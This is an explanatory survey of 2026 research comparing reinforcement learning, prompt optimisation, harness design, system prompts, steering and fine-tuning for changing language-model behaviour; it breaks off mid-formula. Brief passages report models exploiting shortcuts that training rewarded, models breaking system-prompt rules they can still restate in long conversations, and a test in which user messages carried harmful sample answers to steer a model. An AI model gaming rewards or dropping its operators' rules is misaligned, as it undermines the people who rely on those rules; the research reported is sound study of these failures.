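Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 school arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, so training had taught it no new solutions to these problems.

The original model could already solve most of these problems, however. They counted as failures because it got them wrong when it always chose its most likely token. With ordinary sampling, it was right 23.5% of the time on average and solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems that a model almost never solves.

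Du and colleagues also examined a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activations into thousands of separate "features", many of which a person can interpret. They trained one autoencoder on activations from 13 stages of reinforcement learning, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The features that strengthened most responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps. Features for units and for the things a problem was about weakened. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 training steps.

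Much of the measured improvement also came from formatting. The reward required the answer to appear inside a particular marker. Accuracy with this requirement rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. On one problem, the original model found the correct answer, 7, but left out the marker, so the software scored it as wrong.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations without changing its weights. Its accuracy under the strict standard rose to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's. This is good evidence that short training runs on a small model mostly bring out abilities the model already has. It also means that researchers who require a strict answer format can mistake better formatting for better reasoning.

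A small group of features associated with arithmetic didn't fit this account. Removing them from the trained model lowered its accuracy on school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a comparable set of formatting features made almost no difference. But adding the arithmetic features to the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added in that test. These features stayed active throughout a reply in the trained model but faded in the original. Training had apparently changed how the model keeps a calculation going, and adding a constant amount to the original model's activations couldn't reproduce that change.

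### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations on the same hard problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior supervised fine-tuning, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Each model made 16 attempts at each problem, of up to 8,192 tokens each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

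In the main experiment, the base and trained models each ranked the possible next tokens for the reply so far. If their top-ranked tokens differed, the software used the trained model's; otherwise, it sampled the next token from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

| What wrote the reply | pass@1 | Share of the training gain | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – | 30.0% |
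| Base model, restricted power sampling | 9.8% | none | 24.2% |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, base model's top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% | 51% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% | 40.0% |

The 90.5% figure has a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, borrowing recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one pair based on Llama.

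Power sampling tests whether reinforcement learning just makes a model's likely replies more likely. It draws whole replies from the base model's distribution raised to a power, here 4, so a reply twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The software approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and favouring the more probable versions. Karan and Du, who proposed the method in 2025, reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500.

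Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit on MATH-500, where power sampling raised Qwen3-4B from 71.1% to 73.5% and reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. This makes sense for problems where the model's most likely reply is usually wrong, because sharpening then makes the mistake more likely. The length limit may also have hurt power sampling, since the share of AIME replies with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

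The later borrowed tokens were hard to imitate with a rule. In a sample of successful replies, about three-quarters of these tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and about 2% were words such as "Wait", which people often associate with trained reasoning models. In one reply, the trained model supplied "Wait" just after the total 809, and a check for double counting followed. But when the software forced "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. The trained model had learned when a check was useful as well as how to start one.

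The 4% figure understates the change. Replies averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model made some 250 choices in each, and every choice affected what the base model wrote next. If the base model had a one in four chance of making each of those choices, its chance of making all 250 would be about one in 10¹⁵⁰. It could still solve the problem, because a vast number of other replies would also be correct. Coverage therefore has to count solved problems rather than particular texts.

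With 256 attempts, the base and trained models each solved about 61.5% of the problems, a result similar to the crossing curves of Yue and colleagues. Combining the two models at every step solved 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is probably real (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model is less certain (−0.3 to 10.7). Using the trained model for 92% of whole replies and the base model for the rest solved only 61.5%. Some of the trained model's choices therefore seem to help on problems that it misses on its own, perhaps because its replies have become too alike. Running both models at every step takes a lot of computation, so the method is useful for studying training but isn't a practical replacement for it. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that training created reasoning the base model lacked.

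### Why an opening word recovers everything in one study and a third in another

The earlier Olmo-3-7B results are closer to the Qwen3-4B results when the problems are similarly hard. For Olmo, two opening tokens recovered 109% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, 81% on the AMC contest and 49% on AIME 2024. The AIME 2024 figure comes from only 30 problems and isn't far from the 35% that "Alright" recovered for Qwen on AIME.

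Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with worked examples in the prompt. On school arithmetic, the examples raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the contest problems in MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. A good start seems to be enough when the rest of the solution is routine, but a long contest problem has many later points where the model can go wrong.

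The models and cues also differed. Olmo's cue came from a search over 20 openings, while Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's usual first word. A search might have found a better cue for Qwen3-4B.

The 8,192-token limit may also matter. Olmo's cued replies averaged 6,700 tokens even on MATH-500, and AIME solutions tend to be longer. A reply that reaches the limit before giving its answer fails. But the same limit applied to the trained model, so it could have made the cue's share of the gain either larger or smaller.

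### From single steps to long tasks

The best argument that reinforcement learning adds new ability is that making existing skills more reliable can let a model complete tasks it almost always failed before. Suppose a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. Its chance of completing the task is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%, even though the model could already do every step some of the time.

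Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with invented calculation systems that were unlikely to be in any model's training data. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and the model has to combine movements. For example, FWD(ad) is 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) is 33 steps back, so together they make BACK(ec), which is 30 steps back. Other systems used rotors, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

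Of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average rate among them was about 60%. The product of the success rates on the individual steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

A model's failure on all 128 attempts at a problem shows only that its true success rate is probably below 2.3%. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 91% of the time. The models may therefore already have been able to solve some of these problems. The scoring also required an exact match in the final answer box, so some of the gains may have come from learning the unfamiliar notation, much as Du and colleagues' model learned its marker.

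The argument gets stronger as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of completing the task is about one in 30 billion, so no realistic number of attempts would find a solution. At 95% per step, the chance is 36%. If expansion means solving tasks that the model couldn't solve before in a realistic number of attempts, more reliable steps would then create a new ability on the whole task. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test tasks of that length, and the calculation assumes that steps are independent, which they rarely are, since a model may notice and correct an earlier mistake.

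Their training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, while Qwen models mostly avoided this. GRPO maximises the average reward, so it can make a model slightly worse at some tasks if the gains on others are larger.

### Longer training and harder problems

Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. Their method, ProRL, trains for much longer, includes measures to keep the model exploring, and periodically resets the reference model in the KL penalty to the current model. In the reweighting formula, each reset replaces p₀ with a distribution that already puts more probability on right answers, so the gains can compound.

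Wu and colleagues confirm that ProRL expanded what its starting model could do on some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts they tested. ProRL v2 gained 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics. These gains are evidence of expansion, even though ProRL v2 lost more questions than it gained.

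Du and colleagues also continued training after progress had apparently stopped. The plateau came from their training schedule, which had reduced the size of the updates almost to zero. After another 2,000 steps with updates of constant size, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest genuine gain in reasoning. Formatting alone can't explain it, but it is a gain in pass@1. Without results from repeated attempts by the original model at the same problems, we can't rule out that training only elicited an ability the model already had.

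*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* looked for new internal features instead. The researchers trained copies of a model on easy, medium and hard problems, where the hard ones were those the model had failed in eight attempts. They found 35 reasoning-related features that grew only under training on hard problems, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it sounds, because they counted a feature as "emerging" if its link to reasoning words grew sharply, and such a feature could already have been present in the original model.

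The model trained on hard problems also did worse on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics questions, scoring 15.8% compared with 25.4% for a model trained on all the problems. It rarely earned rewards, and those it did earn were often for shortcuts or accidental successes, which training then reinforced. The researchers then rewrote the hard problems, putting the answer into the question and asking for one of the original numbers instead, which gave the model more chances to succeed. Training on the rewritten problems raised the MinervaMath score to 26.5%.

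*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a related argument for ordering the problems from easier to harder. A problem the model never solves produces no reward, so training on it needs outside help to get started. Practice on easier problems may lead the model to solve a harder one occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then directly improve its success rate on that problem. The starting model's abilities limit which problems produce a reward at first, but this limit can move as the model changes.

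### What would count as creating a capability?

Li and Liu propose judging training by "accessible support", the behaviour that a model can produce within a realistic budget. Some behaviour is already common, and training only stabilises it. Some is rare but appears in repeated sampling, and training makes it frequent. A third kind requires the model to get through a series of unlikely steps before it earns any reward. The model cannot produce a fourth kind at all without new information or a different learning process. Li and Liu count a change as creation only if it makes inaccessible behaviour accessible.

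A higher score after training is therefore not enough to show that reinforcement learning taught the model something new. Even if the starting model still fails with many more attempts, researchers need to explain how the trained model learned to succeed, for example through search, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. Li and Liu also object to comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on ordinary examples. A fairer comparison would be with fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, selected by the same checker used in reinforcement learning. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from selecting rare successes rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

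They don't say after how many attempts a behaviour counts as inaccessible, so many of the five-step calculations could count as creation with a cutoff of 128 attempts and as elicitation with a cutoff of 10,000. Those calculations also complicate Li and Liu's view that reward alone rarely gets a model past a barrier. Wang and colleagues used ordinary GRPO, but they supplied the structure by training on single steps of the longer problems.

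The existing studies also fall short of the full test because they usually give the starting model an ordinary prompt. A cue, worked examples or a better harness might have let it solve some of the problems credited to training. Nearly all the studies use open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, many from the Qwen family, and most test mathematics. That may understate what reinforcement learning can add elsewhere. Liu and colleagues argue that coverage stalls mainly in areas where the starting model already had a lot of training, and ProRL v2's results fit this. Newly solved questions made up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics, compared with 0.7% within it.

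## Which method wins on the same task, and at what cost?

In July 2025, Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt rewriter, GEPA, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO on the same model and the same six benchmarks. GEPA scored higher on average and needed far fewer attempts. Later studies have found cases where reinforcement learning does better, and others where combining the two beats either alone.

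### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA splits the available tasks into one set to learn from and one for validation. It starts with a single candidate, the original system with its original prompts. Suppose this is the haulage company's system, with its search and answer modules.

In each round, GEPA picks a candidate, runs it on three tasks and keeps a full record of each run. A scoring function returns a number and, where possible, a written comment, such as "the search never found the subsidiary's handbook". A language model then reads one module's prompt along with the records, scores and comments, and writes a new version of the prompt. It might add, "If the first document names another company, search for that company's handbook." GEPA runs the changed system on the same three tasks. If the score improves, GEPA adds the new candidate to the pool and tests it on the whole validation set.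 Otherwise, it discards the change. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

GEPA keeps the candidate prompts that do best on at least one validation task. It picks one of these at random to build on, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt that is mediocre overall but is the only one to solve the Lyon question can therefore still be the starting point for a better one. Always building on the candidate with the best average tends to get the search stuck. On four benchmarks, that approach raised the average score by 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's rule.

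GEPA's prompts can be long. The original instruction for the second search in HotpotQA was one line, while GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini fills most of a page. It instructs the model to look for documents that the first search missed and not to paraphrase the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

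GRPO learns only from each attempt's score, while GEPA also uses the comments, which can contain facts the model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for an unfamiliar AMD chip, and their scoring function used compiler errors to look up the relevant pages of the manual. A single prompt that GEPA wrote from this feedback raised average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4.25% to 26.85%.

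### The comparison with GRPO

The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. HoVer tests whether a system can find all the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of an answer. In PUPA, the model must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details.

| Benchmark | Untouched | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
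|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts on every benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer, but that figure counts only the 678 attempts GEPA had made on IFBench when it found its best prompt. At that point, a user couldn't have known that the search could stop. Over the full search, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO. This range may understate the difference, because GEPA's totals include validation runs, while GRPO's 24,000 appears to cover training only.

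Most of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On both benchmarks, the system searches Wikipedia in stages, and GEPA received a comment listing the documents the system had not yet found. Its lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one problem. GRPO's win on AIME is also uncertain, because the test has only 30 problems, with five attempts at each.

GRPO's gain of only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts is also suspicious. The use of small LoRA adapters in the main runs is probably not the reason, because training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may have been too low, or the training too short. The rate was 0.00001. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) used rates 10 to 20 times higher to train adapters of a larger Qwen model by reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues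 did try several settings, but they stopped every run at the same number of attempts.

### Longer training reverses the result

Agrawal also co-led a later study, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B for much longer. Its tasks included CodeIO, in which a model predicts a program's output, and a hard version of HoVer. Each training step used 256 attempts, so the 1,100 steps on CodeIO took about 280,000 attempts.

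| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA only | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

On both tasks, GEPA alone delivered only about 40% of the gain from reinforcement learning. These HoVer scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the tasks are harder. But they make it likely that much of the result of the first comparison was due to the fixed budget. GEPA improves a system quickly and then levels off, while reinforcement learning starts slowly and can keep improving it.

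Optimising the prompt before training did not raise the final score, because the model learned during training what the prompt would have provided. Running a new round of GEPA prompt optimisation after every six training steps worked better. The resulting prompts and weights depend on each other. In a separate test on HoVer-hard, the new prompt and trained weights scored 21.2% together, but the trained weights scored only 11.6% with the original prompt, and the new prompt scored only 10.6% with the original weights. On competition mathematics, nearly all the gain came from the weights.

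A better prompt can also produce the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. In a puzzle about finding a path through a network, the untrained model almost never earned a reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress for about 250 steps. When GEPA improved the prompts using feedback on where each attempted path went wrong, training began to earn rewards after about 50 steps. The model solved only a few puzzles with the early prompts, but that was enough for training to build on.

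### When there is a better prompt to find

Prompt optimisation fails when no prompt is much better than the others, or when the search can't tell which one is. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write prompts for a fixed copy of Qwen3-4B. The prompts improved steadily on instruction following but not at all on AIME problems. GEPA showed the same pattern.

To explain this, they split the spread in the measured scores into two parts. For N prompts tested on one question with M attempts each, where prompt n has a true success rate pₙ and the average rate is p̄, the expected variance of the measured scores is

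(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + 1/N · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is sampling noise, and the second is the real difference between prompts, which the search must detect. On AIME, the noise was larger than the real difference. With two attempts at each of 30 problems, noise can shift a prompt's score by 6 points in either direction, so a prompt that is truly 2 points better will often score lower.

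Using more problems reduces the noise but can hide real differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one AIME problem may hurt on another. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on just the two AIME problems whose scores varied most between prompts. The resulting prompt beat GEPA's and also improved a larger model.

Prompt optimisation can help with mathematics, despite the AIME results. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. On MATH-500 problems, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 85.2% to 90.8%. DeepSeek gained mainly by giving complete answers in a form the software could read, while Qwen seems to have solved more problems. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where Agrawal and colleagues had their largest gain. The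 version used here puts the necessary articles in the prompt, so there were no search queries to fix. Prompt optimisation seems to help when the starting prompt leaves a fault that one instruction can correct across many tasks.

Other results for GEPA are weaker than the original ones. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) tested it on a small budget across five models and seven benchmarks. GEPA averaged 59.9%, compared with 59.0% for the unchanged prompts and 61.5% for OPRO, an older optimiser. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to look for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions in the same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found nothing better than the original prompt.

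Small gains in validation can also be luck. If an optimiser tests k prompts on n tasks and keeps the best, Giummarra and colleagues estimate that the winner will appear to gain about

σ/√n · √(2 ln k)

even when no prompt is really better. Here σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new and old prompts' scores. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 tasks and a σ of 18.1 points, this gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt had gained 1.3 points in validation, and it lost 0.8 on new questions.

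### Small trained models against large prompted ones

A small model trained for one job can beat a much larger one that is only prompted. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) used 21,000 labelled examples to train a model to sort written responses by topic. The model was based on RoBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, and it beat GPT-3.5 whether or not GPT-3.5's prompt included examples. GPT-3.5 is very old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

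In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write prompts for GPT-OSS-20B. The small model, called the advisor, is given ten questions with GPT-OSS's answers and whether each was right, and then writes one prompt. GPT-OSS answers the questions again with that prompt, and its accuracy is the advisor's reward in GRPO. After training, the advisor writes a prompt once and isn't needed again.

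| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained advisor | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

The advisor also beat GEPA on the first two benchmarks, but GEPA did better on PlanBench, reaching 50.8%. The scoring favored GEPA, because its score comes from the prompt that did best on a full validation set, while the advisor's is an average over ten prompts with no selection. However, Singhal and colleagues trained a separate advisor for each benchmark, and the two commercial models had no such training.

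Singhal and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, trained only on questions where the prompt made a difference. They compared good and bad prompts in advance and dropped the questions that GPT-OSS answered equally well with either, up to half of the training data. The advisors' prompts also helped models from other families and a model six times larger than GPT-OSS-20B. On a logic test outside the training data, their prompts did about as well as Claude Opus 5's.

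### Improve the harness, then train the model?

In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) used seven office tasks, such as auditing a payroll and sending low-stock alerts. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro improve the harness for a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with a search similar to GEPA's, then fine-tuned the smaller model with LoRA.

| Harness | Further training | Average success |
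|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 29.2% |
| Original | Imitating Gemini | 35.5% |
| Improved | None | 78.0% |
| Improved | Imitating Gemini | 63.1% |
| Improved | Corrected versions of its own attempts | 79.7% |

On these tasks, the new harness added 49 points, while fine-tuning on Gemini's successful runs added only 6. Many of the harness changes supplied information the model could not have inferred, such as the company's overtime rules, or added a tool, such as one for listing every product in stock.

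Fine-tuning on Gemini's runs in the new harness made the model worse on all seven tasks, although Gemini itself scored 93.6% in that harness. Yu and colleagues found that the model had picked up both Gemini's knowledge and its way of planning, which the model couldn't carry out. Planning errors rose from 1.1% of failed runs to 14.6%. In one payroll audit, the model produced the right figures but kept rechecking them, opening the same view 29 times, and never submitted the result.

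The alternative starts from the smaller model's own failed runs. An automated agent finds the step where a run went wrong, and a stronger model rewrites only that step. About 400 of these corrected runs, plus some of the model's own successes, formed the training set. Training on this set avoided the loss from imitation. It also raised the score by 1.7 points, but that gain is less certain because the standard error of the difference is about 1.2.

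### Data, attempts and money

Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA between 45 and 150 training examples per benchmark, and similar or larger validation sets. The examples don't need written solutions, but someone has to supply a scoring function, preferably one that returns an explanation with each score. Optimising prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini on all six benchmarks cost $86. In *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), a simpler method, ReAPO, cost $17.40 and took 5.3 hours on six benchmarks, while GEPA cost $64.50 and took 20.5 hours.

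Yu and colleagues ran three harness searches per task, each with a budget of $20. Fine-tuning afterwards took less than an hour on high-end graphics processors. That doesn't include collecting the runs or having a stronger model correct them.

Reinforcement learning needs many more attempts. Tiwari and colleagues' CodeIO run took about 50 hours, at 163 seconds per step. With GEPA added, each step took twice as long, but the run reached the same accuracy in a third of the steps, so it needed about a third less time and half as many attempts. The calls to the model that rewrote the prompts cost less than $10 per run.

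Counts of attempts can understate how many answers a method requires. Singhal and colleagues report 12,800 attempts for each advisor, but each attempt is a prompt that GPT-OSS then uses on ten questions. Even with one answer per question, that comes to about 128,000 answers per advisor.

### When does training pay for itself?

A long prompt costs money on every call, while training costs money once. Suppose, with invented prices, that the haulage company can either add 2,000 tokens to every prompt or spend $500 on training that makes them unnecessary. At $0.50 per million input tokens, the extra text costs $0.001 per call, so the training pays for itself after 500,000 calls, which would take almost seven years at 200 questions a day.

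In general, with a training cost F, n extra tokens, a price p per token and a discount d on repeated text, the break-even number of calls is

F / (n · p · (1 − d))

When many requests begin with the same text, a provider can cache the model's processing of that text and charge less for reading it again. According to OpenAI, cached tokens cost up to 95% less, depending on the model (*OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family*, 2026). With that discount on every call, the company would need 10 million calls to break even.

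Real prompts may be shorter. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA lengthened a prompt for checking tool calls from 358 tokens to 1,599 and raised accuracy by 1.5 points on one measure and 2.8 on another. At the invented price, the extra 1,241 tokens would cost as much as $500 of training after about 806,000 uncached calls.

The calculation assumes that the trained model does equally well without the prompt and costs the same to run. It also leaves out reply length, which can matter more than the prompt. For example, the code-interpreter training by Feng and colleagues cut about 4,000 tokens from the average reply. At an invented output price of $2 per million tokens, that would save $0.008 per call, and $500 of training would pay for itself after 62,500 calls.

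### Which models can outsiders train?

Outsiders can't fine-tune Claude through Anthropic's API, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reports that the service covered only versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning, which would exclude all GPT-6 models. According to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of those two models for existing customers, but they are older than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

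A company that has already fine-tuned an OpenAI model can keep using the fine-tuned version only until OpenAI retires the underlying model, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The company would then have to train another model.

Training a downloadable model such as Qwen, Gemma or GPT-OSS doesn't require owning the hardware. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* ran its reinforcement learning on Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's service for training open models remotely. It also used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite prompts, which requires only ordinary access.

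Prompts and harnesses can also be reused with other models. Prompts that GEPA generated for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts generated for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The harness that Yu and colleagues built around Qwen3-Coder raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 84.4% to 93.6%. Reuse doesn't always help, and some tuned prompts have made other models worse. But trying an old prompt on a new model takes only a few test runs, whereas a LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained on.

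## Which method changes behaviour most reliably, and what else does it change?

The haulage company may also want its assistant to stay polite with an angry driver, admit when the handbook has no answer, and refuse to show one employee another's pay. It can put these rules in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, or train the model on examples of good conduct. A developer with access to the model's internals can also adjust its activations while it writes, which is called steering.

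A model that follows a rule in a short test may break it in a long conversation or on an unusual request. The company also needs to know what else the change altered, whether anyone can inspect it, and whether it can be undone.

### System prompts in long conversations

The system prompt stays in the context throughout a conversation, but it makes up a shrinking share of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which deals with models that play assigned characters, cites several studies of how models drift from their instructions during a conversation. In 2024, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds, and Yan and colleagues found that models gradually dropped users' rules and returned to their default behaviour. In 2026, Robinette and colleagues found that compliance fell in several model architectures as conversations got longer.

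A model can break a rule that it can still state correctly. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) introduces DriftBench, a benchmark in which a model develops a proposal under fixed constraints while the user presses for changes such as "Add one more component". A judge rates the final proposal from 0 to 4 for keeping to the constraints, and any score below 4 counts as non-compliance. If a non-compliant model can still restate the constraints with at least 80% accuracy, the case counts as "knows-but-violates". The rule was still available in the context in such cases, so a larger context window wouldn't have helped.

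Drift may level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared a model's probabilities at each turn with those of a reference, such as a larger model, given the same conversation, and found that the gap didn't keep growing without limit. But a reference model could drift too, which this measure would miss, and drift may still settle at too high a level for a rule about confidential pay.

System prompts can also conflict with other text. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote user messages that contained harmful sample answers and told the model to continue in the same way. They then added a system message that marked the samples as untrusted evidence. A human rater checked some of the resulting replies and found none misaligned. But the check was small, and the researchers did not try adapting the user messages to get around the system message.

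A strict system prompt can also block instructions that the developer wants the model to follow. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put a benchmark's restrictive instructions into the system prompt of a harness called a Recursive Language Model. In all 10 cases tried with GPT-5.2, the harness stopped working as designed.

Behaviour learned in training can override a prompt. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to estimate nutrition from meal descriptions in English. They then tested the models with descriptions in other languages and asked for answers in the same language as the description. The original models complied 77.3% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 1.9%, so the trained behaviour had carried over to a situation where it was unwanted.

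### Prompts compared with steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering as ways to make two small Gemma-2 models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their replies to ordinary instructions. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. The trained methods used up to 144 examples per concept.

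A judge model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. The table shows each model's average over two sets of concepts.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
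| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (adds a direction learned from examples) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means (adds the gap between average activations with and without the concept) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting tied for first on the smaller model and was well ahead on the larger one. Stronger steering also made replies fit the instruction less well.

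Activations were more useful for detecting a concept than for controlling it. Difference in means scored 0.942 at recognising text that contained the concept, and a language model asked to do the same job scored 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In a reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated sparse autoencoders. When Jørgensen and Hansen used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, the autoencoders scored close to LoRA on the benchmark. That is a large improvement, but LoRA itself scored far below prompting on the larger model.

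AxBench tests replies of at most 128 tokens to single instructions, so its results don't cover long conversations, where prompting is least reliable. It also tests behaviours such as mentioning a bridge, which is much simpler than being honest.

### What a model loses in fine-tuning

Tang and colleagues compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight were fine-tuned for mathematics, eight for programming and three for nutrition. The mathematics models improved from 11.3% to 56.0% on the AIME 2024 contest, but their score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. The nutrition models learned their answer format so thoroughly that one gave a carbohydrate value in reply to "Hello, world!".

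Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points across eleven measures. Two of those measures, both from the nutrition models, fell by more than 75 points each. Without them, the average drop is still about 24 points.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so Chen, Razin and colleagues included safety tests in their study of forgetting, *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights on one task at a time and tested them on others. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning caused much more for a similar gain on the new task.

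### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with various training settings, and tested for forgetting on half a dozen unrelated benchmarks. As the models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task, their scores on those benchmarks hardly changed, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

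The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers had moved from the original model's on the new task. If p₀ is the original model and p the trained one, the measure is the KL divergence
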